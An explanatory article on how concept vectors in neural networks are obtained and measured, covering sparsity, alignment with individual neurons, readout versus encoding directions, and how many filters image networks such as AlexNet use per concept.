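# Sparsity of concept vectors, their alignment with neurons, and their geometry in neural networks

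## Concept vectors, neurons and the bases they are compared in

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's activations that stands for something people can name, such as "dog", "French text" or "honesty". Researchers fit these vectors to labelled examples, then use them to test whether a trained network carries information about a concept and how its output changes when they push the activations along that direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name "concept activation vector" and tested image classifiers for concepts like "striped". Researchers now also look for directions in language models that stand for behavioural traits. They still disagree about how many of a network's neurons each vector involves and whether the angles between vectors mean anything.

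### Activations as points in a space

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units called neurons. For any input, each neuron takes a numerical value, called its activation. If a layer has three neurons with activations 4, 0 and 1, the list (4, 0, 1) is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their spaces have as many dimensions. This space is called activation space, and the coordinate system formed by the neuron axes is its native basis.

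A direction in this space gives each neuron a weight. The direction (1, 0, 0) is the first neuron alone, while (0.8, 0.6, 0) mixes the first two neurons in the ratio four to three and gives the third no weight. How far an input lies along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the point (4, 0, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), this is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 3.2. A concept vector is sparse if most of its weight is on a few neurons. In the limiting case, where all the weight is on one neuron, it is axis-aligned.

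The convolutional layers of an image network consist of filters, small pattern detectors that each sweep the whole picture and produce a map of activations. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) gives each filter a single weight, so one filter counts as one neuron. By this count, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 neurons. Kim and colleagues instead gave every position in every filter's map its own entry, which makes the vectors far longer.

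### Two ways to obtain a concept vector

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. A dog in the photograph raises A's activation by 2 and doesn't change B's. Brightness raises both activations equally, by anything from 0 to 10, and photographs with dogs are on average as bright as those without. A photograph of brightness 3 produces activations of (3, 3) without a dog and (5, 3) with one.

The simplest way to get a vector for "dog" is to subtract the average activations for other photographs from the average for dog photographs. Dog photographs average (7, 5) and the others (5, 5). The difference is (2, 0), which points along neuron A's axis, so one neuron seems enough to represent the concept.

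The other way is to train a linear classifier, which means searching for weights and a threshold such that the weighted sum of activations is above the threshold for dogs and below it otherwise. Neuron A alone can't distinguish the two cases, since an activation of 5 could mean a dog in a dim picture or no dog in a bright one. A minus B separates them perfectly, because it equals 2 with a dog and 0 without. The classifier's weights are therefore (1, −1), and the concept seems to involve two neurons, with B's weight as large in magnitude as A's even though dogs do not affect B.

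The classifier and the difference of means are both right, but they measure different things. The classifier's weights are a readout vector, the mix of neurons that best detects the concept. The difference of means estimates the encoding direction, along which the activations move when the concept is present. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls influences like brightness "distractors" and shows the same divergence in a two-neuron simulation. It also tests real images with planted concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, for which the true encoding direction is known. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to that direction, while the classifier separated the two groups better. The number of neurons a concept is said to use therefore depends on which kind of vector the researcher examines.

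Kim and colleagues found concept vectors by training classifiers. *FastCAV* (2025) instead takes the direction from the average activation over all images to the average over the concept images. This has the same direction as the difference between the averages for concept images and other images. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) averages a language model's activations while it writes under prompts that call for a trait, then subtracts the average under prompts that call for the opposite trait.

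*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) stresses that the vector also changes with the random images used as negative examples and with randomness in the classifier's training. Even a random set of images in place of the concept examples will yield a "concept" vector. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times, and keeping only concepts whose effect on the network's output was consistent across runs.

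### Human concept bases

A study of how a network encodes concepts needs a specific list of concepts. Kim and colleagues describe a network's state as a point in a space whose axes are things like neurons, and human understanding as a different space spanned by concepts. They describe interpreting a network as mapping its space onto the human one. The human concept basis is the list of labelled concepts or rated properties that a study uses to represent human understanding. "Basis" is a loose term here because human concepts usually aren't independent of each other, as the members of a mathematical basis must be.

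The best-known list of concepts for images is BRODEN, which *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled from five existing datasets. It has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, each an English word with at least ten examples. The concepts are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. People have marked the exact pixels for most concepts, but scene and texture labels cover whole images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Because labels overlap like this, it would be odd to expect the vectors for "cat" and "leg" to be perpendicular. Bau and colleagues also acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it responds to something recognisable that is missing from BRODEN.

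For grammar, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". BLiMP, an English benchmark of such pairs, has 67 sets covering 12 kinds of grammatical phenomena. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of 1,000 pairs from each kind. Because the two sentences otherwise match, unrelated differences are less likely than they are between photographs of dogs and random photographs.

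Word ratings come in degrees instead of dividing words into two groups, so a weighted sum of neurons that predicts the rating replaces the classifier. In one collection, people rated 13,915 English words for pleasantness, for how activating they are, and for the sense of control they convey. "Calm" scores 6.9 for pleasantness and 1.7 for activation, while "panic" scores 2.6 and 6.4.

### Four questions that sound alike

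A concept may need more than one neuron to represent it. For example, fire engines might activate one neuron that responds to red things and another that responds to trucks. The red neuron alone would also respond to tomatoes, so identifying a fire engine requires both.

The number of concepts a neuron responds to is separate from the number of neurons a concept vector uses. A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. If dogs activate only neuron 7, and cars also activate only neuron 7, then both concept vectors are as sparse as possible, but the neuron is polysemantic. Fong and Vedaldi ask separately whether a filter is enough for a concept and whether it is exclusive to that concept.

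Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any single input. A layer can have very sparse activations even if its vector for a broad concept is not sparse at all. For example, if a layer has 200 neurons, each tuned to a different species of animal, a photograph of a zebra activates only one of them, but the vector for "animal" must put weight on all 200.

Suppose dogs activate one neuron in a layer and cats activate another, and we rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The distances between photographs don't change, and a linear classifier works just as well once its weights are rotated too. But each new axis mixes dogs with cats, so a concept that took one coordinate now takes two. The neurons' own axes are therefore special in this layer, whereas rotation would lose nothing in a layer whose concept directions were spread evenly. Bau and colleagues framed these as rival hypotheses.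 Either meaningful concepts lie along most directions, so that any axis would look interpretable, or training produces a special basis aligned with single neurons.

De Varda and colleagues point out that a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several things, can still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all the neurons would.

### The single-neuron view and the distributed view

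The argument is older than today's networks. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, named its two extremes, one neuron for each concept and a "fully distributed, holographic alternative". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave what became the standard definitions. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit, while in a distributed one, each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. The definition of a distributed representation combines two of the questions above, which is one reason people still conflate them.

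Hinton and colleagues favoured distributed patterns mainly because they help a network generalise. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" is a similar pattern over the same units, those adjustments also raise the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. With one unit per animal, this doesn't happen unless the designer adds a mechanism that spreads activity between related units. The same effect can also make unrelated facts interfere with each other. Perpendicular patterns would prevent both the interference and the generalisation. Hinton and colleagues conceded that a local scheme with spreading activity is hard to distinguish from a distributed one.

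*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) treats the activity of a single unit as a "subsymbol", which is finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. On this account, one ordinary concept corresponds to many subsymbols, so a neuron could have a definite role without matching any concept on a list made by people.

Neuroscience has the same split between single-neuron and distributed representations. Some cells in the visual cortex are tuned to the orientation of an edge, and some in the human medial temporal lobe fire for one particular person whatever the format. But some cells in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once and change their tuning with the context, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In the lecture *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) called the distributed view the prevailing one among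 neuroscientists. de Varda and colleagues treat the question as open, with an answer that depends on the brain region and the task, and this fits the examples better.

Fong and Vedaldi point out that AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters while BRODEN alone has 1,197 concepts, so the layer cannot give each concept its own filter. It also cannot give each concept a direction perpendicular to all the others, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. When superposition benefits a network is a theoretical question, studied mainly in small artificial networks.

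### MLP neurons and the residual stream

In language models, "neuron" can mean two different things. Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that all read from and write to one running sum of activations, called the residual stream. Each block also contains a feed-forward layer, or MLP, with its own hidden units. The MLP neurons are these units, taken just after a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

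That function makes an MLP's computation depend on its axes. A common choice sets negative values to zero, so (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (0, 1.41). The function leaves these unchanged because neither is negative, and rotating back gives (−1, 1) instead of (0, 1). The MLP's native basis is therefore privileged by construction, meaning that the architecture treats its axes differently from rotated ones.

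No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. Training could still make its axes special, for instance because the usual training algorithm scales each weight's update separately, but whether it does has to be measured. So evidence about one kind of neuron does not carry over to the other.

### What depends on the answers

If the neuron axes are arbitrary, de Varda and colleagues argue, then reading single neurons reveals no more than reading random directions. If the axes are privileged, methods that ignore them miss real structure. Many researchers who distrust neurons use extra computation to train a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are about as sparse a basis without extra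 training, and that around a hundred of them are enough to control how a model handles subject–verb agreement.

It also matters whether distances between concept vectors reflect differences in meaning. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review by Schwalbe (2022), lists it as a desirable property that similar concepts get similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. Rotating the axes does not change it, so the question does not depend on whether single neurons are meaningful. Some results suggest that related concepts do get similar vectors. Kim and colleagues found that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. When Fong and Vedaldi fitted vectors to mark out a concept's pixels, the nearest neighbours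 of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). But when they fitted the vectors to tell whether a concept is in the picture at all, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "muzzle" and "paw".

The choice between classifiers and differences of means can matter even more. In the earlier example with neurons A and B, suppose cats raise B by 2, just as dogs raise A by 2. The difference-of-means vectors for dogs and cats then have a cosine of 0, so the two concepts look unrelated. For the same layer and photographs, classifiers that separate each animal from photographs with neither give (1, −1) for dogs and (−1, 1) for cats. These vectors have a cosine of −1, so the concepts look like exact opposites.

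## How sparsity and alignment with neurons are measured

A fitted concept vector almost never contains exact zeros. In a layer of 4,096 neurons it has 4,096 weights, most of them small, so the number of neurons it "uses" depends on how a researcher summarises the weights. Common summaries can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the method that produced the vector affects all of them.

### Summaries of a single vector

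The simplest summary is a count of the weights above some threshold. This count ranges from 1 to d, the number of neurons, and depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In a random direction across 4,096 neurons, about 2,900 weights exceed a tenth of the largest one, and about 240 exceed half of it.

The participation ratio needs no threshold. For weights v₁ to v_d, it is the sum of the squares, squared, divided by the sum of the fourth powers:

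(v₁² + … + v_d²)² / (v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴)

The participation ratio equals 1 if one neuron has all the weight and n if n neurons share the weight equally, so it ranges from 1 to d, the number of neurons. For the vector (4, 3, 0, 0), the squares add up to 25 and the fourth powers to 337. The participation ratio is 25²/337, or about 1.85, which is slightly under 2 because the two nonzero weights are unequal.

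The usual measure of alignment is the largest cosine between the vector and any neuron's axis, ignoring signs. This is the size of the largest weight divided by the length of the vector. The vector (4, 3, 0, 0) has length 5, so its largest cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. An axis-aligned vector scores 1. The minimum is 1/√d, for a vector whose d weights all have the same size.

Rotating the axes can turn (4, 3, 0, 0) into (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). The length is still 5, but the participation ratio rises to 4 and the largest cosine falls to 0.5. Both of these measures depend on the neuron axes as well as on the direction itself.

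Because the participation ratio uses fourth powers, a few large weights can dominate it. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 10 and 1,000 others each have a weight of 0.3. The participation ratio is only 3.6, even though the small weights contribute 90 of the total squared length of 190. Keeping only the top four neurons because the ratio is 3.6 would discard almost half of the vector's squared length.

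Some studies report kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation, minus 3. Kurtosis is close to d if only one weight differs from zero, and −2 if all weights have the same size and half are negative. When the mean weight is near zero, kurtosis is d divided by the participation ratio, minus 3, so it adds no information. This relation fails when most weights have the same sign. For example, kurtosis is undefined for (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros.

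### What chance would produce

A participation ratio of 300 is much lower than that of a random direction in a wide layer. A random direction's weights behave like draws from a normal distribution. If their average square is 1, their average fourth power is 3, so the participation ratio in a layer of d neurons is about d² / 3d, or d/3. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the largest weight is typically about 3.8 and the vector's length is about √4,096 = 64, so its largest cosine with any neuron is about 0.06.

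| Measure | One neuron only | Random direction | All weights equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, 256 neurons | 1 | about 85 | 256 |
| Participation ratio, 4,096 neurons | 1 | about 1,365 | 4,096 |
| Largest cosine, 256 neurons | 1 | about 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Largest cosine, 4,096 neurons | 1 | about 0.06 | 0.016 |
| Kurtosis, 4,096 neurons | about 4,090 | about 0 | −2 (half negative) |

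A concept vector whose largest cosine with any neuron is 0.19 is therefore unremarkable in a layer of 256 neurons. The same value would be unusually high in a layer of 4,096, where the most closely aligned of 1,000 random directions would reach only about 0.08.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the participation ratio of 1,036 concept vectors in language models with eight to nine billion parameters. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations on stories that express a concept, such as compassion, and on matched stories that express its opposite, such as cruelty. In the middle layers of each model family, the median participation ratio was in the hundreds. The models' residual streams have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, so a random direction would score roughly 1,200 to 1,365. The concept vectors are therefore more concentrated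 than random directions, but far from aligned with a single neuron.

A random direction is too easy a baseline to beat if some neurons vary much more than others. Even with randomly assigned concept labels, the difference between the two groups' average activations will tend to be largest on the most variable neurons, and its participation ratio will fall below d/3. Shuffling the labels and refitting the vector gives a fairer comparison.

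De Varda and colleagues gave every neuron the same variance before fitting readout weights, then randomly rotated each layer ten times and refitted the weights each time. They counted a model's readouts as sparse only if the median kurtosis on the original axes was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the rotated versions. All 12 of their language models met this criterion.

### Detection with a limited number of neurons

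A researcher can restrict the classifier to k neurons and plot how well it detects the concept as k grows, instead of summarising a finished vector. This kind of classifier is called a k-sparse probe. A common measure of its performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

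In the earlier example, a dog raises neuron A by 2 and brightness raises both A and B. If brightness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, the AUROC is 0.68 for A alone, 0.5 for B alone, and 1 for the difference A minus B. The curve therefore rises from 0.68 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 2.

The number of neurons needed depends on the accuracy required, so the whole curve of accuracy against the number of neurons, k, is more useful than the accuracy at any one value of k. Accuracy must be measured on examples that weren't used to choose the neurons, because the neuron that scores best out of thousands on the training examples does so partly by chance. The curve also depends on the search algorithm, because there are too many sets of 50 neurons out of 4,096 to try them all.

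### Concepts per neuron and neurons per concept

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, measure how many neurons it takes to predict a concept and how many concepts each neuron helps predict. They designed these scores for models that compress images into a short code, but the scores work for any layer. They compute both from an importance matrix R, with a row for each neuron and a column for each concept. R_ij is the importance of neuron i for predicting concept j, which for a linear predictor is the absolute value of the neuron's weight.

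Completeness measures how close a concept is to needing only one neuron. First scale the concept's column so that it adds up to 1. Its completeness is 1 minus the entropy of the column:

C_j = 1 + Σᵢ R_ij log_L R_ij

Entropy measures how evenly the importance is divided, and taking logarithms to base L, the number of neurons, keeps it between 0 and 1. Completeness is 1 if a single neuron has all the importance and 0 if every neuron is equally important. Disentanglement applies the same formula to a neuron's row, scaled to add up to 1, with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 for a neuron that helps to predict only one concept and 0 for a neuron that is equally important for all of them. The overall disentanglement score weights each neuron by its share of the total importance, so unused neurons hardly affect it.

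Suppose a study examines two concepts in a layer with three neurons. If "dog" depends only on neuron 1, and "car" depends equally on neurons 2 and 3, disentanglement is 1. Completeness is 1 for "dog" but 0.37 for "car". If both concepts depend on neuron 1 alone, completeness is 1 and disentanglement is 0. Schwalbe mentions a cruder alternative, counting the concepts to which a filter contributes.

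Completeness is easy to misread because it is logarithmic. A score of 0.5 means that a concept relies equally on 64 neurons in a layer of 4,096, for example, but on only 16 in a layer of 256. Raising the number of neurons in the layer, L, to the power 1 − C, where C is the completeness, converts the score to an effective number of neurons, which makes layers of different widths easier to compare. A random direction across 4,096 neurons has a completeness of about 0.03.

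Disentanglement also depends on which other concepts are in the list. Eastwood and Williams tested independent properties, such as the colour of an object and the angle of view. In a list with overlapping labels, like BRODEN, a neuron that responds only to cats also helps to predict "leg", so its disentanglement falls even though it is perfectly selective.

The disentanglement score also depends on the type of predictor. Eastwood and Williams compressed 200,000 rendered images of a teapot into codes of ten numbers, then predicted two viewing angles and three colour values from each code. With a linear predictor, the code from principal component analysis, a standard compression method, scored 0.29. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees and measures importance by how often they split on a variable, the same code scored 0.50. For a variational autoencoder, a type of neural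 network, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.86. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses a third predictor, gradient-boosted trees, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Some concepts cannot get a perfect completeness score in practice. The teapot's horizontal angle is circular, so a single number representing it would have to jump between 359 degrees and 0. Several of the learned variables looked like sines and cosines of the angle instead. A circular concept can therefore need two neurons even when its encoding is clean.

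Information can also be easy to extract from a code with low scores. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a code in which every variable is a mixture of all the underlying properties. A linear probe can recover each property perfectly, yet disentanglement can be 0. The paper therefore measures ease of use separately, by plotting a probe's error against its capacity, such as the maximum depth of its decision trees. The resulting "explicitness" score is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. In one of the paper's experiments, a ten-number code and a 500-number code both retained almost all of the information, but explicitness was 0.72 for the ten-number code and 0.93 for the 500-number code. Eastwood and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a linear probe has more weights to adjust when the code is wider. For the same reason, differences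 in detection between layers of different widths may partly reflect the widths.

### Readout vectors and encoding directions

All of these measures can differ between the readout vector and the encoding direction of the same concept. In the dog example, the encoding direction is (1, 0), with a participation ratio of 1 and a largest cosine of 1. The readout vector is (1, −1), with a participation ratio of 2 and a largest cosine of 0.71.

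Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) raised this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They imagined a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. Their simplest case has the same structure as the dog example, with noise such as a heartbeat in place of brightness.

In another, more serious example from Haufe and colleagues, the averages for two conditions differ by 3 units in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio (1, 2). Its largest cosine with any channel's axis is 0.89, and that axis is channel 2, which contains no signal. Channel 2 still helps detection, because including it raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. According to Haufe and colleagues, non-zero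 weights on two channels prove only that at least one of them contains the signal.

They also derived a way to get from a readout vector to an encoding direction. For a single concept, multiply the readout weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

a ∝ Σw

Each neuron's entry in a is then proportional to the covariance between its activation and the classifier's output. In the dog example, if half the photographs contain dogs, neuron A has a variance of 9.33, neuron B has a variance of 8.33, and their covariance is 8.33. With w = (1, −1), the entry for A is 9.33 − 8.33 = 1 and the entry for B is 8.33 − 8.33 = 0. This gives the correct result, (1, 0).

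The readout and encoding vectors are guaranteed to point the same way only if the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain data hardly ever meet the first condition. Neurons in artificial networks are often correlated too. Pahde and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights for their planted timestamp. In the difference of means, these neurons responded to the timestamp, but the classifier also gave large weights to neurons that responded to other things.

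However, the difference of means also includes anything that happens to accompany the concept in the examples. If the dog photographs were brighter by 1 on average, the difference would be (3, 1) instead of (2, 0), and neuron B would seem to encode dogs. Matched examples, such as minimal pairs of sentences, reduce this risk, but no formula applied afterwards can separate the part of the difference that belongs to the concept from the rest.

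### How fitting and scaling change the count

Classifiers usually include a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a ridge penalty to the sum of their squares. Suppose 100 neurons are near-copies and all respond to the concept. A weight of 1 on one neuron then gives almost the same output as a weight of 0.01 on each of the 100. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so ridge spreads the weight evenly. The sum of absolute values is 1 in both cases, so an L1 classifier tends to use only the one or few neurons that have a slight advantage. The participation ratio is close to 100 with ridge and can be close to 1 with L1. Slightly different training data could also change which neurons the L1 classifier uses.

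Eastwood and Williams's linear scores are hard to compare with de Varda and colleagues' kurtosis because the scores use an L1 penalty and the kurtosis uses a ridge penalty. If an L1 classifier uses only one of 100 neurons, that neuron is enough for the classification, but the other 99 may also contain the information.

Ridge can also concentrate the weight on fewer neurons. In the dog example, a ridge penalty of strength λ (on the scale of the neurons' variances) gives weights proportional to (8.33 + λ, −8.33). Without a penalty, the ratio is (1, −1) and the participation ratio is 2. At λ = 10, the ratio is (1, −0.45) and the participation ratio is 1.4. At λ = 100, they are (1, −0.08) and 1.01. A strong penalty removes weight from neurons that only serve to cancel noise, and as λ grows, the classifier's direction approaches that of the difference of means. So a study that reports a neuron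 count from a ridge classifier should also report the penalty strength.

If a neuron's activations become 1,000 times larger, its entry in the difference of means also becomes 1,000 times larger, but its weight in an unpenalised classifier must become 1,000 times smaller to produce the same output. Pahde and colleagues showed in a simulation that this effect can turn a classifier's vector away from the true encoding direction. In their image networks, rescaling the neurons before training brought the classifiers' vectors closer to the true direction, though the difference of means was still closer.

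Researchers usually correct for differences in scale between neurons by subtracting each neuron's mean activation and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights then show how the readout is distributed over neurons. But anyone who wants to add the vector to the network's activations has to convert it back to the original scale, which may make it look sparser or denser.

A few coordinates of a transformer's residual stream often take far larger values than the rest, which can make a vector look almost axis-aligned even if those coordinates are useless for detecting the concept. For example, if a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has weights of typical size 1, changing one weight to 100 lowers the participation ratio from about 1,365 to about 2 and raises the largest cosine to 0.84. Some of the concentration that Scherbakov and colleagues found could come from such coordinates, since they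 applied the formula to differences of unscaled activations.

A few tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes) with unusually large activations can also distort the results. De Varda and colleagues found that in most of their models, the first token of a sentence, and sometimes the last, had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others. This inflated their results until they left those tokens out.

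### Which measure answers which question

Four simplified layers show how the measures can give different results. In the fourth, the concept shifts the activation of each of 100 neurons by 0.3 standard deviations, and the noise is independent across neurons.

| How the layer encodes the concept | Participation ratio of the encoding direction | Largest cosine | AUROC, best single neuron | AUROC, all neurons |
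|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, no noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron, and a second that shares its noise | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 100 identical copies, no noise | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 weak, independent clues | 100 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The participation ratio of the encoding direction is the right measure of how many neurons change when the concept is present, provided the neurons are on a common scale. It can't distinguish 100 neurons that carry copies of the same signal from 100 neurons that each carry a weak clue. The curve of a detector's performance against k, the number of neurons it uses, is a better guide to how many neurons it needs. The curve would show that one neuron is enough for the copies, while the weak clues need dozens.

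The largest cosine shows whether the concept's direction coincides with a neuron's axis. A single neuron can still be an excellent detector of the concept when this value is low, as the 100 copies show, so a search for "dog neurons" should test the neurons one at a time. Testing whether a dog neuron also responds to cars requires a measure that compares several concepts, such as disentanglement. To claim that the neuron axes are special, a researcher has to show that the same measure gives a different result on rotated axes.

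## How many filters an image network uses for a concept

Most direct counts of filters per concept date from 2014 to 2020 and come from convolutional networks such as AlexNet and VGG16. They are partly of historical interest, because vision transformers have replaced those networks in most leading image models. Comparable counts for transformers are hard to find. Detecting a typical concept takes between 8 and 50 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and adding more makes little difference. For a few concepts, a single filter works as a rough detector.

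### The search for grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for equivalent filters in a version of AlexNet. They defined a true cat filter as one that responds strongly to all cats and only to cats. They cropped objects of 20 classes out of photographs, ranked the crops by each filter's activation, and used average precision to measure how consistently each class ranked above the others. A filter's average precision for cats is 1 if every cat ranks above everything else. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that came close.

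Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 filters of the last convolutional layer. They sorted the filters by the size of their weights in the classifier and retrained it on only the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. The table gives the number of filters needed to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision obtained with all 256.

| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
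|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

The 90% column is the better guide to how many filters a class needs. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the class's share of the crops, so a common class like "person" scores well above zero by chance and can reach half of its full score with few filters. After further training on the 20 classes, the numbers fell slightly.

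Agrawal and colleagues also compared each class's 50 most useful filters with those of every other class. They found little overlap between most classes and more between related ones. Two random sets of 50 would share about a fifth of their filters.

### A label for every filter

Network Dissection starts from the filters instead of the concepts. Bau and colleagues named each filter after the BRODEN concept it matches best. To measure the match, they found the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then enlarged the filter's activation map to the size of each image, marked the pixels above that level, and compared the marked region with the regions people had labelled.

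The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose a filter marks 500 pixels, cats cover 1,000, and 300 pixels are in both regions. Then 1,200 pixels are in at least one region, and the IoU is 300/1,200 = 0.25. The IoU is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The pixel counts are totals over many images, so a good match in one image has little effect on the IoU.

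Bau and colleagues called a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since the filter in the example would pass even if only 58 of its 500 marked pixels were on a cat. But a useful detector can also have a low IoU, because IoU is also lower when a filter marks only part of an object. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe an "airplane" filter in VGG16 with an IoU of 0.09. A threshold on its strongest activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both groups.

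People found many of Network Dissection's labels reasonable. For 194 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, crowd workers agreed with a human-written description. For these filters, a second group of workers accepted 91% of the human descriptions, and workers accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels. In the first layer, workers accepted only 37% of its labels, partly because BRODEN has few names for simple patterns.

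A label doesn't show that the filter is enough to detect the concept, or that it responds to nothing else. Several filters can get the same label, and a filter that passes the threshold for five concepts is listed under only the best match. Rotating the axes sharply reduced the number of concepts with a detector, so the labels do reflect something about individual filters, but they don't establish how many filters the network uses for each concept.

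### How Net2Vec counts filters

Fong and Vedaldi asked how much a combination of filters improves on the best single filter for each BRODEN concept. They mainly studied AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They had pixel labels for 682 concepts and image labels for 1,189.

In the segmentation task, the aim is to mark the pixels that belong to the concept. Fong and Vedaldi recorded every filter's activation at every position, then reduced each activation to 1 if it was in that filter's top 0.5% and to 0 otherwise. Next they learned one weight per filter. The combination marks a position if

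w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_K b_K > 0

where K is the number of filters in the layer and b_k is the 1 or 0 for filter k at that position. Training adjusts the weights until the marked region matches the labelled one as well as possible. The score is the IoU on images that played no part in the training. For comparison, they picked the single filter with the best IoU on the training images and scored it on the same new images.

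The classification task is only to tell whether the concept appears anywhere in the picture. Here they kept the full activations and averaged each filter's map into one number. They learned a weight for each filter, plus a threshold, and measured accuracy on equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

To find out how many filters a concept needs, they followed Agrawal and colleagues. They kept only the F filters with the largest weights and learned new weights for those alone, because the old weights had been learned with all the filters present. These F filters need not be the best set of that size. If two filters are near-copies, both may rank high even though the second adds nothing. A better search could therefore find smaller sets that work just as well.

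### Combinations usually beat the best filter

The table shows, for each convolutional layer of AlexNet, the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages count ties and narrow wins as well as large ones, so they don't measure how much the extra filters help. The average gains were substantial, however, and for some colours the combination scored up to four times as high as the best single filter, so one filter doesn't fully capture even a concept this simple.

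The remaining concepts, such as the 24.3% in layer 5 segmentation, reflect problems in fitting the weights and are not evidence that a single filter encodes a concept. A combination that includes every filter can always match the best single filter by giving the others zero weight, so it should do worse on new images only if the fitting went wrong. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that most of the segmentation failures are tiny objects, which fill only around 1% of the picture on average. Layer 5 divides the picture into a 13 by 13 grid, so an object of that size covers only one or two positions, and training was unstable. A few other concepts had too few examples, so the weights overfit the training images. In classification, a lack of examples was the usual cause. Of the 133 failures in layer 5, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, and all but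 one had fewer than 100.

The number of filters needed before performance levels off depends on the kind of concept and the task. In layer 5 segmentation, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories, and was close to its best for scenes at about 15.

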